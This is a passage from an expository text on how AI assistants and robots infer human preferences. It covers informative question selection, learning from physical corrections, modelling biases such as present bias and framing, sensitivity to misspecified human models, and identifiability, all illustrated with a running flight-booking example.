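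The other objection is that the assistant learns about θ only through its model of how θ affects behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues name accurate modelling of users as one of the two main obstacles to larger assistance games, alongside planning under uncertainty. In the booking example, an assistant that expects right answers 88.1% of the time will ask at a belief of 0.6 and follow the answer. If a discount label on the wrong flight makes her right only 55% of the time, asking gives 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, which is worse than the 6 from not asking. A separate learning module with the same model would misread her answers too, so this is not a reason to prefer one. But the single policy also uses the model to decide when and what to ask, so a mistake in the model affects those decisions as well.

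The argument that the assistant should aim for a single policy is therefore strong. In practice, most systems use a shortcut, such as choosing the next question by a simple rule or updating one best estimate during the task.

### Choosing the most informative question

One common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain:

expected information gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if θ were known).

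Researchers measure both terms as entropy, in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The second term removes the uncertainty unrelated to what the assistant is trying to learn.

In the booking example with a belief of 0.6, the traveller's answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits. If the assistant knew which flight was right, the answer would still have an entropy of 0.53 bits, because she makes mistakes. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.46 bits. At a belief of 0.95 the gain is 0.10 bits, although the answer can't change the booking. A question can therefore have positive information gain when its value of information is zero. Information gain is easier to use because the assistant doesn't have to work out what it would do after each answer, but it is a poor guide to when to stop asking.

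In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had a robot generate pairs of possible movements and ask a person which was better. The robot picked pairs whose answers would rule out as much as possible of the remaining range of reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues later picked pairs by expected information gain instead. Choosing questions is harder for an assistant that works in ordinary language, because it can't list all the questions it might ask or all the tastes a person might have.

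*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose both the candidate hypotheses and the questions. In a game of 20 Questions, the model first lists a varied set of candidates for the hidden person or thing. It checks each candidate against all the earlier answers and discards those that don't fit. It then proposes several questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each remaining candidate. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

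The second term in the formula lowers the score of questions whose answers would be hard to predict even if the person's identity were known. Suppose the candidates for the hidden person include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Hugh Laurie. The model can't predict whether the person is European or whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal. Identifying the person would settle the first question but leave the second uncertain. In the researchers' illustration, the first question gains 0.80 bits and the second 0.01. A rule that looked only for unpredictable answers would rate them almost equally.

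The researchers tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with telling the model to ask an informative question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on the animals.

| How the questions were chosen | Animals identified |
|---|---|
| The model writes each question directly | 45% |
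| The model picks the best from the proposed questions | 70% |
| The program picks the question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83% |
| The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain | 93% |
| As above, but without discarding candidates that contradict earlier answers | 25% |

The last row shows how much depends on the belief. On its own, the model often proposed animals that earlier answers had already ruled out, and it became overconfident in a few candidates. Both problems grew worse as the game went on, and good question selection could not make up for them.

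Film tastes were a harder test. The assistant asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films after each answer. A language model playing the user rated the films against a written profile. The method produced better-rated recommendations than direct prompting, but by a smaller margin than in 20 Questions. Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer brought no improvement, because some unpredictable answers, such as a user's favourite ice cream, reveal nothing about films. The method helped most when the models asking and answering the questions were from different families. This is encouraging because real people also won't answer as the model expects, but the study did not include any. The number of questions was also fixed, so the assistant never had to decide whether another question was worth the user's time.

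An assistant may also ask about the wrong thing if it is confident for bad reasons. Suppose the traveller was distracted when she booked her first ten flights and looked only at the prices. Her bookings seem to show that she doesn't mind long layovers, so an assistant that asks about whatever it is least sure of will not ask about layovers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robot arms. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which a person may attend to some features and neglect others.

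An earlier method by the same researchers sorts the features into three groups. The new method keeps the estimates for features the person demonstrated well, discards the estimates for relevant features the person neglected, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot chooses its questions by expected information gain, so it then asks about the neglected features, whose weights are now the most uncertain. It can also tell the person which feature is uncertain and ask them to concentrate on it.

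In simulations, an arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, with a person nearby in both cases. The researchers scored each method by the true quality of the movements it ranked highest. The edited belief beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions. The gains are largest early on, when the standard method's questions are still correcting errors it learned from the demonstrations.

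In the simulations, telling the person what to focus on worked well at first, but the results later got worse when only one feature had been neglected. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others. A traveller who compares only layovers, for example, can show that she prefers short ones, but not how much she would pay for them.

Twelve people then tested the method on the coffee task, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features. Both the edited belief and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. However, participants did not significantly prefer them, and one was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. The robot was told from the start which features had been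 neglected, so the study tested the questions only after a correct diagnosis. In the simulations, where the robot had to diagnose this itself, it sometimes discarded good estimates and so started out worse.

### Reading a push as evidence

People also correct an assistant without being asked. Robot arms traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way but returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

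Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of its features, such as its height above the table and its distance from a laptop. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and takes the result as the path the person would have preferred. It then revises its weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path).

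The step size α determines how much one push changes the estimate. The formula approximates the most probable θ if people push to get a better path but prefer not to push harder than necessary. This is a form of Boltzmann choice with a penalty for the effort of pushing.

Suppose the arm is carrying a cup, its weight on height is zero, and α is 0.01. A person pushes the arm down, which lowers the average height of the planned path by 15 cm. The weight on height becomes −0.15 per centimetre, so lower paths score better. The robot immediately plans a new path and carries the cup lower for the rest of the movement. In a user study, this robot did the task better and with less effort from people than one that only gave way to each push.

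The method is fast enough to use during a movement because it leaves out most of what makes an assistance game hard to solve. It keeps one best estimate instead of a full belief, and the robot never chooses a movement just to see how the person reacts. The robot still learns as it does the task, much as the booking assistant learned from holding a flight.

One push can also change several features. If pushing the cup down brings it 5 cm closer to the laptop, the formula lowers the weight on distance from the laptop by 0.05, even though the person may not have been thinking about the laptop.

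### When the robot lacks the relevant feature

A worse error occurs when the person is correcting something the robot does not represent. Suppose the robot tracks height and the laptop, but not how close it comes to the person. The arm passes near her face, and she pushes it away. The push happens to raise the arm by 3 cm, so the robot infers that she likes the cup higher. It will carry the next cup higher and just as close to her face.

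A full belief does not prevent this mistake, because Bayes' rule divides the probability among the robot's candidates, which involve only height and the laptop. The robot can use the rule to find which candidate fits best, but not to detect that all of them are wrong.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues identified a sign that a push may concern a missing feature, and they developed the idea further in 2020. Such a push is an inefficient way of changing the features the robot knows about. In the example, the person pushed hard to the side, when a light push upwards would have been enough to raise the arm by 3 cm. The robot therefore compares her effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the two are close, it learns from the push as usual. If she used much more effort than necessary, it assigns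 the push a low β and barely changes its weights. In a study with a real arm, this reduced the amount the robot learned by mistake.

The same check would help an assistant that tracks only price and duration. If a traveller who usually chooses consistently turns down a cheap, fast flight that leaves at six in the morning, no weights on price and duration explain the choice well, so the assistant should hardly change them. But a low β doesn't identify the missing feature, and would also result from a careless click. This is a good time to ask an open question, such as what was wrong with the flight, because the traveller's answer can reveal a dislike of early mornings that price comparisons would not.

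The check fails when the features in the assistant's model can fit the person's choices with the wrong weights. In the earlier example of discount labels on cheap, slow flights, assuming that the traveller places little value on her time fits her bookings well, so the estimated β stays high and the assistant keeps learning the wrong weight.

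## Systematic bias in a person's choices

An assistant that knows how strongly discount labels sway the traveller can subtract their effect. To do this, it must first decide which of her choices are mistakes, and then it needs a formula for the bias.

### What counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic gap between choice and preference, so unlike noise it does not average out. Ignorance and unusual taste don't average out either, and both can look like a bias. Ignorance means that the person lacks a fact, such as that the cheap fare excludes luggage, and her choice changes once she learns it. A bias usually remains even when she knows the facts. She may know that the "was $320" on the label is invented and still feel that $200 is a bargain. With unusual taste, choice and preference match. A traveller who books flights with long layovers that few others would want may do so because she enjoys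 layovers.

A person might buy a sweet snack every afternoon and say each time that she wishes she hadn't. The cause could be a taste for sweets or a bias, depending on whether her choice or her wish reflects her preference. Her choice is too regular to be noise, and she isn't acting out of ignorance, because she knows what is in the snack and how sluggish she will feel at five o'clock.

A choice is a mistake if it differs from what she would choose for herself if she knew the relevant facts, had time to think and did not have the snack in front of her. The assistant's and her doctor's views of sugar don't count. If she would still pick the fruit under those conditions, buying the snack is a mistake. If she says she regrets it only because people expect her to, she prefers the snack and her remark is misleading evidence.

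Besides consistency over time and across wordings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists two further signs of a genuine preference: it predicts what the person does, and it fits with her related attitudes. These tests would show that a wish is not a genuine preference if she voices it only when someone asks in a disapproving tone. In the snack case, they do not show whether the wish or the habit reflects her genuine preference, because both may be stable for years. The wish does not predict her behaviour, but we would also expect that if she had a bias.

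### Present bias

Most models of choice over time assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward by an amount that grows with the delay:

present value = U / (1 + k × delay).

The constant k measures how strongly the person favours the present. A reward's value falls steeply with delay at first and then levels off, so her ranking of two rewards can change as they come closer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example with k = 1 per day. The person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, she switches to the $100.

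The formula can also produce the snack habit. Suppose the sweet snack gives 5 units of pleasure and 8 units of displeasure two hours later, while the fruit gives 2 units of pleasure and no displeasure. With k = 1 per hour, the snack is worth 5 − 8/3 = 2.33 at the counter, more than the fruit's 2. If she orders an hour ahead, the snack is worth 5/2 − 8/4 = 0.5 and the fruit 2/2 = 1, so she orders fruit. Without discounting, the snack is worth −3.

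*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a similar reversal. A person, again with k = 1, gets a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising one step later and 30 from the benefits one step after that. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

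Skalse and Abate point out that "better" then has no single meaning, since exercising is best by her first ranking and going home is best by her second. Applying the standard of calm reflection means choosing the first ranking. That choice is a judgement about which of her views deserves authority, and it can't be derived from a discounting formula. In the snack case, her own statements give the judgement some support, because she disapproves of the purchase both before and after she makes it.

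### False beliefs

A person with false beliefs may choose sensibly by her own lights. She weighs each outcome by the probability she gives it:

expected utility = Σ (her probability of the outcome) × U(outcome).

Suppose the traveller thinks she has a 30% chance of missing a short connection, but the true chance is 5%. Missing it would cost her $200, so she will pay up to $60 extra for a direct flight, though the real risk justifies only $10. An assistant that assumes she knows the true chance will conclude that a missed connection costs her $60 / 0.05 = $1,200.

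*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives formulas for people who systematically distort probabilities. The formula for the illusion of control raises each true probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to one. With n = 2, the traveller perceives a 5% risk of missing the connection as 0.3%. The formula for optimism multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the value of the outcome), so good outcomes seem likelier than they are when ω is positive and less likely when it is negative.

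If the traveller revises her 30% estimate as soon as the assistant shows her the airline's record, she only lacked information. If she keeps overestimating the risk, she has a bias. The assistant needs the same formula to interpret her earlier bookings in both cases, but showing her the record solves the problem only if she lacked information.

### Imperfect memory

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who reason well from a faulty memory. The simulated user stores what they have seen, but at every step each stored sighting of an important object has a fixed probability m of turning blank. The user then works out what is probably true from the remaining sightings and usually takes the best action given that belief. If m = 0.4, a sighting has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of surviving five steps.

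The test is a T-shaped maze. The user has to look at an object in a room at the bottom of the T, then walk to the arm that holds the same object. With perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight there. At m = 0.4, the user lingers to see the object several times, and at m = 0.7, the user walks off, forgets and goes back to check. A user who instantly forgets everything guesses without looking. An observer who assumed good memory would struggle to explain the last three behaviors.

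To infer m, the assistant considers eleven rates from 0 to 1 and, for each, keeps a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After every action, it shifts weight towards the rates and memories that made the action likely. The error in its estimate, averaged over all the true rates, fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Some rates were hard to tell apart at first. For example, when the true rate was 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling.

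The researchers then let an assistant choose between doing nothing, giving a reminder for a small penalty, and recommending a move for a larger one. It learned not to intervene with users who had good memory, and to give moderately forgetful users reminders as well as advice, often just before the turn. Users with m of 0.9 or more got mostly direct advice, since they would probably forget a reminder immediately.

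All the users were simulated and followed the assistant's own model of memory. The assistant also knew the maze and the user's goal, so it had to learn only the memory rate. With a real traveller, it would also have to learn her preferences, and someone who keeps rereading the luggage rules may be forgetful or may care a lot about luggage.

### Framing and order

A framing effect occurs when the description of an option changes the choice although the option stays the same. People choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. The simplest formula adds a term for the description to the utility:

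apparent utility = U(option) + b × (1 if the option carries the frame, 0 if not).

The discount label works this way, with b = $30. For order effects, *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) proposes that a voter who sees the options one at a time approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything seen so far. Suppose the traveller is asked to mark the flights she would consider. She finds all three acceptable, and likes A best and C least. If the list runs C, B, A, she marks all three. If A comes first, she marks only A, and an assistant that treats unmarked flights as unacceptable will be wrong about B and C. Showing the flights in random order spreads the effect evenly across them, but the order can still affect her choices in any single list.

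People's estimates also move toward numbers they saw earlier, an effect called anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment for which researchers recruited 312 people. Those who saw an irrelevant number before the information they needed for an estimate stayed closer to that number than those who saw it afterwards. If the true value were $300 and the irrelevant number $500, the average results would correspond to estimates of about $398 when the irrelevant number came first and $364 when it came afterwards. An assistant that opens with its most expensive flight may therefore make the other flights look cheap.

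Framing effects complicate the definition of bias because a person may have no settled preference for the frame to distort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such an answer gives some information about which considerations matter to the person. But if a traveller has never thought about whether she prefers a window seat, the question of how far the wording moved her from her true preference has no definite answer. The paper recommends improving the question in such cases and interpreting the answers cautiously.

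### Walking past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues combined hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs in one Bayesian calculation. Their simulated people walk across a small grid to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut shop. One branch is slightly nearer to the start, and the other is beside the shortest route to the café.

Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, reaches the second doughnut shop and goes in. Wanting only doughnuts would not explain her walk, because the other branch was nearer, and neither would wanting only the café. Alice is a *naive* planner, who discounts hyperbolically but assumes that she will feel later as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is a *sophisticated* planner, who foresees that she would give in. She takes a longer route that avoids the shop and eats at the café.

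The following invented numbers produce both walks. A doughnut gives 6 units on arrival and takes away 4 one step later, for a total of 2. The café gives 5 units on arrival and 5 more one step later, for a total of 10. The discounting constant k is 1 per step.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 2 | 1.00 |
| Second doughnut shop | 3 | 0.70 |
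| Café by the short route | 5 | 1.55 |
| Café by the long route | 7 | 1.18 |

Alice sets out for the café by the short route because that option has the highest value, 1.55. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 2.92, so she chooses the doughnut. Beth knows that the short route ends in a doughnut, which is worth 0.70 from where she stands, so the long route is her best option.

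An assistant can also reason in the other direction, from a person's route to their preferences. Suppose it knows k and the value of a doughnut but not the value of the café, and that the walkers make no random errors. If Alice is naive, the café's total value must be at least 6.5, or she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and less than 13.7, or she would have resisted the doughnuts at the door. If Beth is sophisticated, the café's total value must be at least 8.5, or the long route would not have been worthwhile, and less than 13.7, or she could have trusted herself to resist the doughnuts on the short route. An assistant that doesn't account for temptation would conclude from Alice's lunch that she likes doughnuts best, and would treat the strange route as noise.

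False beliefs could also explain these choices. Alice may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open. If the noodle shop was closed, Beth may not have known and may have been heading there before she settled for the café. We could then infer from her long walk that she likes noodles, but nothing about temptation. Evans and colleagues therefore kept a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and discounting.

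Three experiments compared the results with people's judgements. In the first, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated several explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes without that history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the calculation ranked the same three explanations highest.

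The third experiment showed 50 people a walker who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. Of these subjects, 54% still thought the walker preferred the café, and the calculation gave this a probability of 0.59. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The margin of error for the human judgements was 7 points, so the subjects may have been evenly split. The walkers were also invented, so agreement with human observers shows that the inferences are natural, but not that they would be correct for a real person. The researchers call for a better standard than human judgement.

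### Giving suspect answers less weight

Writing down a formula for every bias is laborious. The method of Horter and colleagues, which the discussion of random error introduced, needs only an estimate D of how likely it is that a bias influenced a given answer. It then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (t − D))),

where t is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half and s controls how sharply it drops. With t = 0.5 and s = 10, an answer with a 10% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.98 and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

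D depends on the answer the person chose as well as on the question. In the well-known Linda puzzle, people read about a former student activist and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone with statistical training who answers correctly keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people. A method that discounted every answer to the question would lose the most useful ones.

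The large gain in accuracy reported earlier came from training data in which biased answers won three comparisons in four. Horter and colleagues also varied that proportion. When biased and correct answers won equally often, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 47.9% when β was fixed at 1. When biased answers won five times as often as correct ones, accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 1.8% for the fixed β. The accuracy of a second model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after.

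The researchers simulated the biased answers, and their judge consistently misread certain biases. They used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find out where to reverse its verdicts. The method also discards suspect evidence instead of correcting it. If nearly every cheap flight carries a discount label, the assistant would have to disregard most of the traveller's bookings. With a formula for the label's effect, it could use them all.

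A language model now decides which answers to distrust, which again raises the question of whose standard applies. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that their method reinterprets answers only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is good for the Linda puzzle, because the rules of probability determine the correct answer and the person would probably accept the correction. It is weaker for the snack, where an assistant that discounted her purchases as biased might be overruling a preference.

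### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues found that an assistant can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it has the right model of the bias.

The traveller's choice between the five-hour flight at $200 and the four-hour flight at $215 illustrates why. Without a label, the faster flight is $25 better for her, and at β = 0.05 she takes it 78% of the time. If a label on the slower flight sways her as much as a $30 discount would, her choice is nearly even, so it depends more on exactly what an hour is worth to her. Measured by Fisher information, an assistant that knows the size of the label's effect learns 42% more about that value from the labelled choice. If the label were on the flight she already preferred, it would make her choice more predictable and less informative.

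Chan and colleagues studied choices that unfold over many steps. In the standard description of rational planning, a situation is worth

V(now) = max Σ P(next) × (reward + γ × V(next)),

where P(next) is the probability of each next situation under an action, γ is the discount factor and "max" means taking the best action. They created each bias by changing one part of the formula. A short-sighted person has a smaller γ or plans only a few steps ahead, a loss-averse person exaggerates negative rewards, and an optimist has distorted probabilities. In 20 small random environments, every kind of bias they tried except loss aversion was more informative than rationality at some strength, once there were enough observations.

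A driving simulation shows how this happens. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars however much they care about speed, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges if they care less. Starting from four equally likely preferences, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 0.50 after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, but only 0.25, the same as at the start, after watching one who planned seven steps ahead.

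These gains depend on using the right model of the person. Treating biased people as merely noisy, using Boltzmann choice with a fixed β, could produce estimates worse than the prior, in which case the assistant would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the assistant concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

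An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. The assistant usually still did better than with the noisy model if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or if it confused two forms of short-sightedness. But it needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than it would have from a rational one. Nearly all of these results come from simulation, which the researchers chose because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to score the estimates.

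An assistant that doesn't know the strength of a bias can try to estimate it along with the preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for language models playing games about shared resources. Their model allowed for discounting, planning only a short way ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action and occasional lapses. It predicted new choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning. But accurate prediction is limited evidence that the estimated preferences are right, because different mixtures of preference and bias can fit the same choices. As Evans and colleagues note, a model may predict perfectly that a smoker will smoke without capturing the smoker's wish to quit.

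### How much a slightly wrong model costs

No formula for a person's biases will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the formula leads to a small error in the estimated preferences. In the flight example, this depends on which flights the traveller chooses between. Suppose the label is worth $30 to her and the assistant believes it is worth $25. From many choices between flights that differ by an hour, the assistant will estimate the value of her time at $35 an hour instead of $40. If the flights differ by only six minutes, it attributes the same $5 to a tenth of an hour, so its estimate is wrong by $50 an hour. In both cases, the $5 error changes the predicted probability of her choice by at most about 6 percentage points.

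Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove results on both sides of this question. The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the assistant's model predicts, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the assistant infers. This person deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the data, and there is no reason to expect a real bias to follow that pattern.

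The good news is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × (error in the model of the person).

The model's error here measures how far its predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c describes how sharply the likelihood of her choices falls as the parameters move away from their best values. Comparing flights that differ by six minutes instead of an hour makes c a hundred times smaller, so the limit on the squared error is a hundred times larger. This matches the tenfold increase from $5 to $50.

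The limit holds only if c is positive for every possible choice. Roughly, this means that a person who favours vanilla less as chocolate becomes more rewarding must not swing back to vanilla as chocolate's reward rises further. A simple navigation task breaks this condition, but with the biases simulated in three grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model.

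They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these landings and treated it as the true model of human behaviour. As they moved the assistant's model of the human from near-perfect play towards this program, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. The test had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, and combined ten people's landings in one program, so it is modest evidence about learning many preferences of one individual.

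Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that the squared distance between reward parameters is a poor measure, since two reward functions can be very close by that measure yet rank every course of action in opposite order. They also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Using a measure based on how rewards rank courses of action, they prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds for a small error about how actions change the world.

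Suppose visiting a place gives a person a reward of 9,900 on arrival and a penalty of 10,000 when she leaves one step later. The visit is worth nothing with a discount factor of 0.99, but it is worth 100 with a factor of 0.98. If her true factor is 0.98 and the assistant assumes 0.99, it will see her go out of her way for a visit it calculates to be worthless, and it will have to infer another reward, one that doesn't exist, to explain her choice. With larger rewards and penalties, a smaller difference between the factors has the same effect.

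By contrast, they find that an error in β is harmless, because it rescales the rewards without changing their order. That result assumes the assistant knows exactly how often the person takes each action. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when the assistant has only a few answers, too high a β makes it overreact to slips.

These proofs concern guarantees, which a single strange reward function can break. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that limiting the possible reward functions could remove some of the bad cases, as long as the true one is still included. An assistant that scores flights by price, duration, stops and departure time cannot represent huge rewards and penalties that almost cancel, so it avoids that failure, but it will be wrong in a different way if the traveler cares about something else.

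The reply that typical errors do less damage is reasonable for an assistant that models the right kind of bias but is somewhat wrong about its strength. It does not cover an assistant that has missed the bias altogether. Chan and colleagues simulated ordinary biases such as short-sightedness, and treating them as noise was sometimes worse than learning nothing. The traveller's assistant makes the same mistake if it leaves discount labels out of its model. With flights an hour apart, it will settle on $10 an hour for someone whose time is worth $40.

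## What choices alone cannot identify

Suppose the assistant adds discount labels to its choice model. If every slow flight it offers takes an hour longer than the fast one and carries a label, the traveller's choice depends on the dollar value she puts on an hour minus the dollar amount by which the label sways her. The model predicts the same bookings whether she values an hour at $40 and the label sways her by $30, she values it at $10 and the label has no effect, or she values it at $60 and the label sways her by $50. After 100 bookings in which the choice was nearly even, the assistant knows the difference to within about $4, and after 10,000 to within about 40 cents, but it still has no evidence about which of the three explanations is true.

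Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* for a given kind of data if they give every possible set of such data the same probability:

P(D | φ₁) = P(D | φ₂) for every D.

Here φ stands for a person's preferences and biases together, and D for the data. The parameters are *identifiable* if no two different values of φ are equivalent, so that unlimited data would single out the true one. When two explanations are equivalent, their likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

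P(φ₁ | D) / P(φ₂ | D) = P(φ₁) / P(φ₂).

An assistant that initially assigns φ₁ twice the probability of φ₂ will still do so after any number of bookings. Having too little data is a different problem. After the traveller's first two bookings, the value of an hour of her time could have been anywhere from $28 to $60, and further bookings could narrow that range.

What we can identify depends on the kind of data we have. If some of the labelled flights take two hours longer than the fast flight, the value of the time saved minus the effect of the label is 2 × 40 − 30 = $50 under the first explanation and 2 × 10 − 0 = $20 under the second, so bookings can distinguish the two. But bookings cannot show whether the $30 is an error or the pleasure of getting a bargain, whichever flights are offered.

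### Ambiguity about a rational person

Even a perfectly rational person's choices don't fully reveal their preferences, but this is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for when it is harmless in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group together all reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Unlimited data can identify the right group but not which reward function in it is correct. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function in the group leads to the same result.

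Adding $100 to the utility of every flight, for example, changes no choice between flights. An assistant that only picks flights can ignore this constant, but one that decides whether a trip is worth taking needs to have seen the traveller turn down whole trips to estimate it. The overall scale of her utilities, which choices cannot separate from β, does not affect the ranking of flights either.

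A person who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of her preferences. Suppose flights A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0 to one traveller and 10, 2 and 0 to another. Both always choose A over B and B over C. But a standby ticket with an even chance of A or C is worth 1.5 to the first traveller, who should take B instead, and 5 to the second, who should take the ticket. If they instead chose with Boltzmann noise, an assistant could tell them apart, since at β = 1 the first would pick A over B 73% of the time and the second 99.97%. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity than perfect ones. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on having enough data to know every choice probability exactly.

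When choices have later consequences, there is a further ambiguity called *potential shaping*. It changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number to each situation, with zero for situations that end the process. The change acts as a bonus or penalty that the person gets on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it. The bonuses cancel over a whole course of action, so the best choices stay the same.

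Suppose a direct flight costs the traveller $60 more than a connecting flight, on which she has a 10% chance of missing the connection and spending the night at the airport. The table shows two reward functions in dollars, ignoring discounting.

| What she minds | Reward for booking the connection | Reward for a night at the airport | Value of the connection at 10% risk | Value at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
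| The night at the airport | 0 | −200 | −20 | −100 |
| Booking a connection | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The direct flight is worth −60 in both cases, so at 10% risk both reward functions predict the same bookings. If a storm raises the risk to 50%, a traveller who minds the night should fly direct. An assistant that has settled on the other reward function will book the connection, which leaves her $40 worse off on average.

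The second row comes from applying potential shaping to the first, with Φ = −200 for the night at the airport, averaged over the 10% risk. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that rewards related in this way predict the same behaviour under the old probabilities but can predict different behaviour under new ones. The averaging causes the failure. If the assistant had recorded the −200 as a penalty for missing the connection, instead of spreading it over every booking, it would have given the right advice in the storm.

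But the bookings give the assistant no reason to record it that way. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on how an action turns out, the choices of a rational or Boltzmann chooser determine only each action's average reward under the probabilities at the time. Wherever those probabilities change, the learned reward could be almost anything. The researchers also find that most kinds of data are enough to work out the best course of action if the probabilities stay the same. Perfect comparisons are an exception, for the reason the standby ticket illustrates.

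Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward function that fits a person's choices without explaining them. The assistant sets the reward for each choice to the logarithm of how often the person makes it. If the traveller books the connection 88% of the time, booking it gets a reward of −0.13 and flying direct gets −2.12. These rewards reproduce her behaviour perfectly but contain no information about what she thinks of nights at airports.

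### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied this problem in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe people or firms that choose repeatedly and consider later consequences. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, explain it by counting. With A options in each of X situations, there are A × X payoffs to find. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the data supply only (A − 1) × X independent numbers. With two options in three situations, the economist must find six payoffs from three numbers. John Rust published this result in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended it in 2002.

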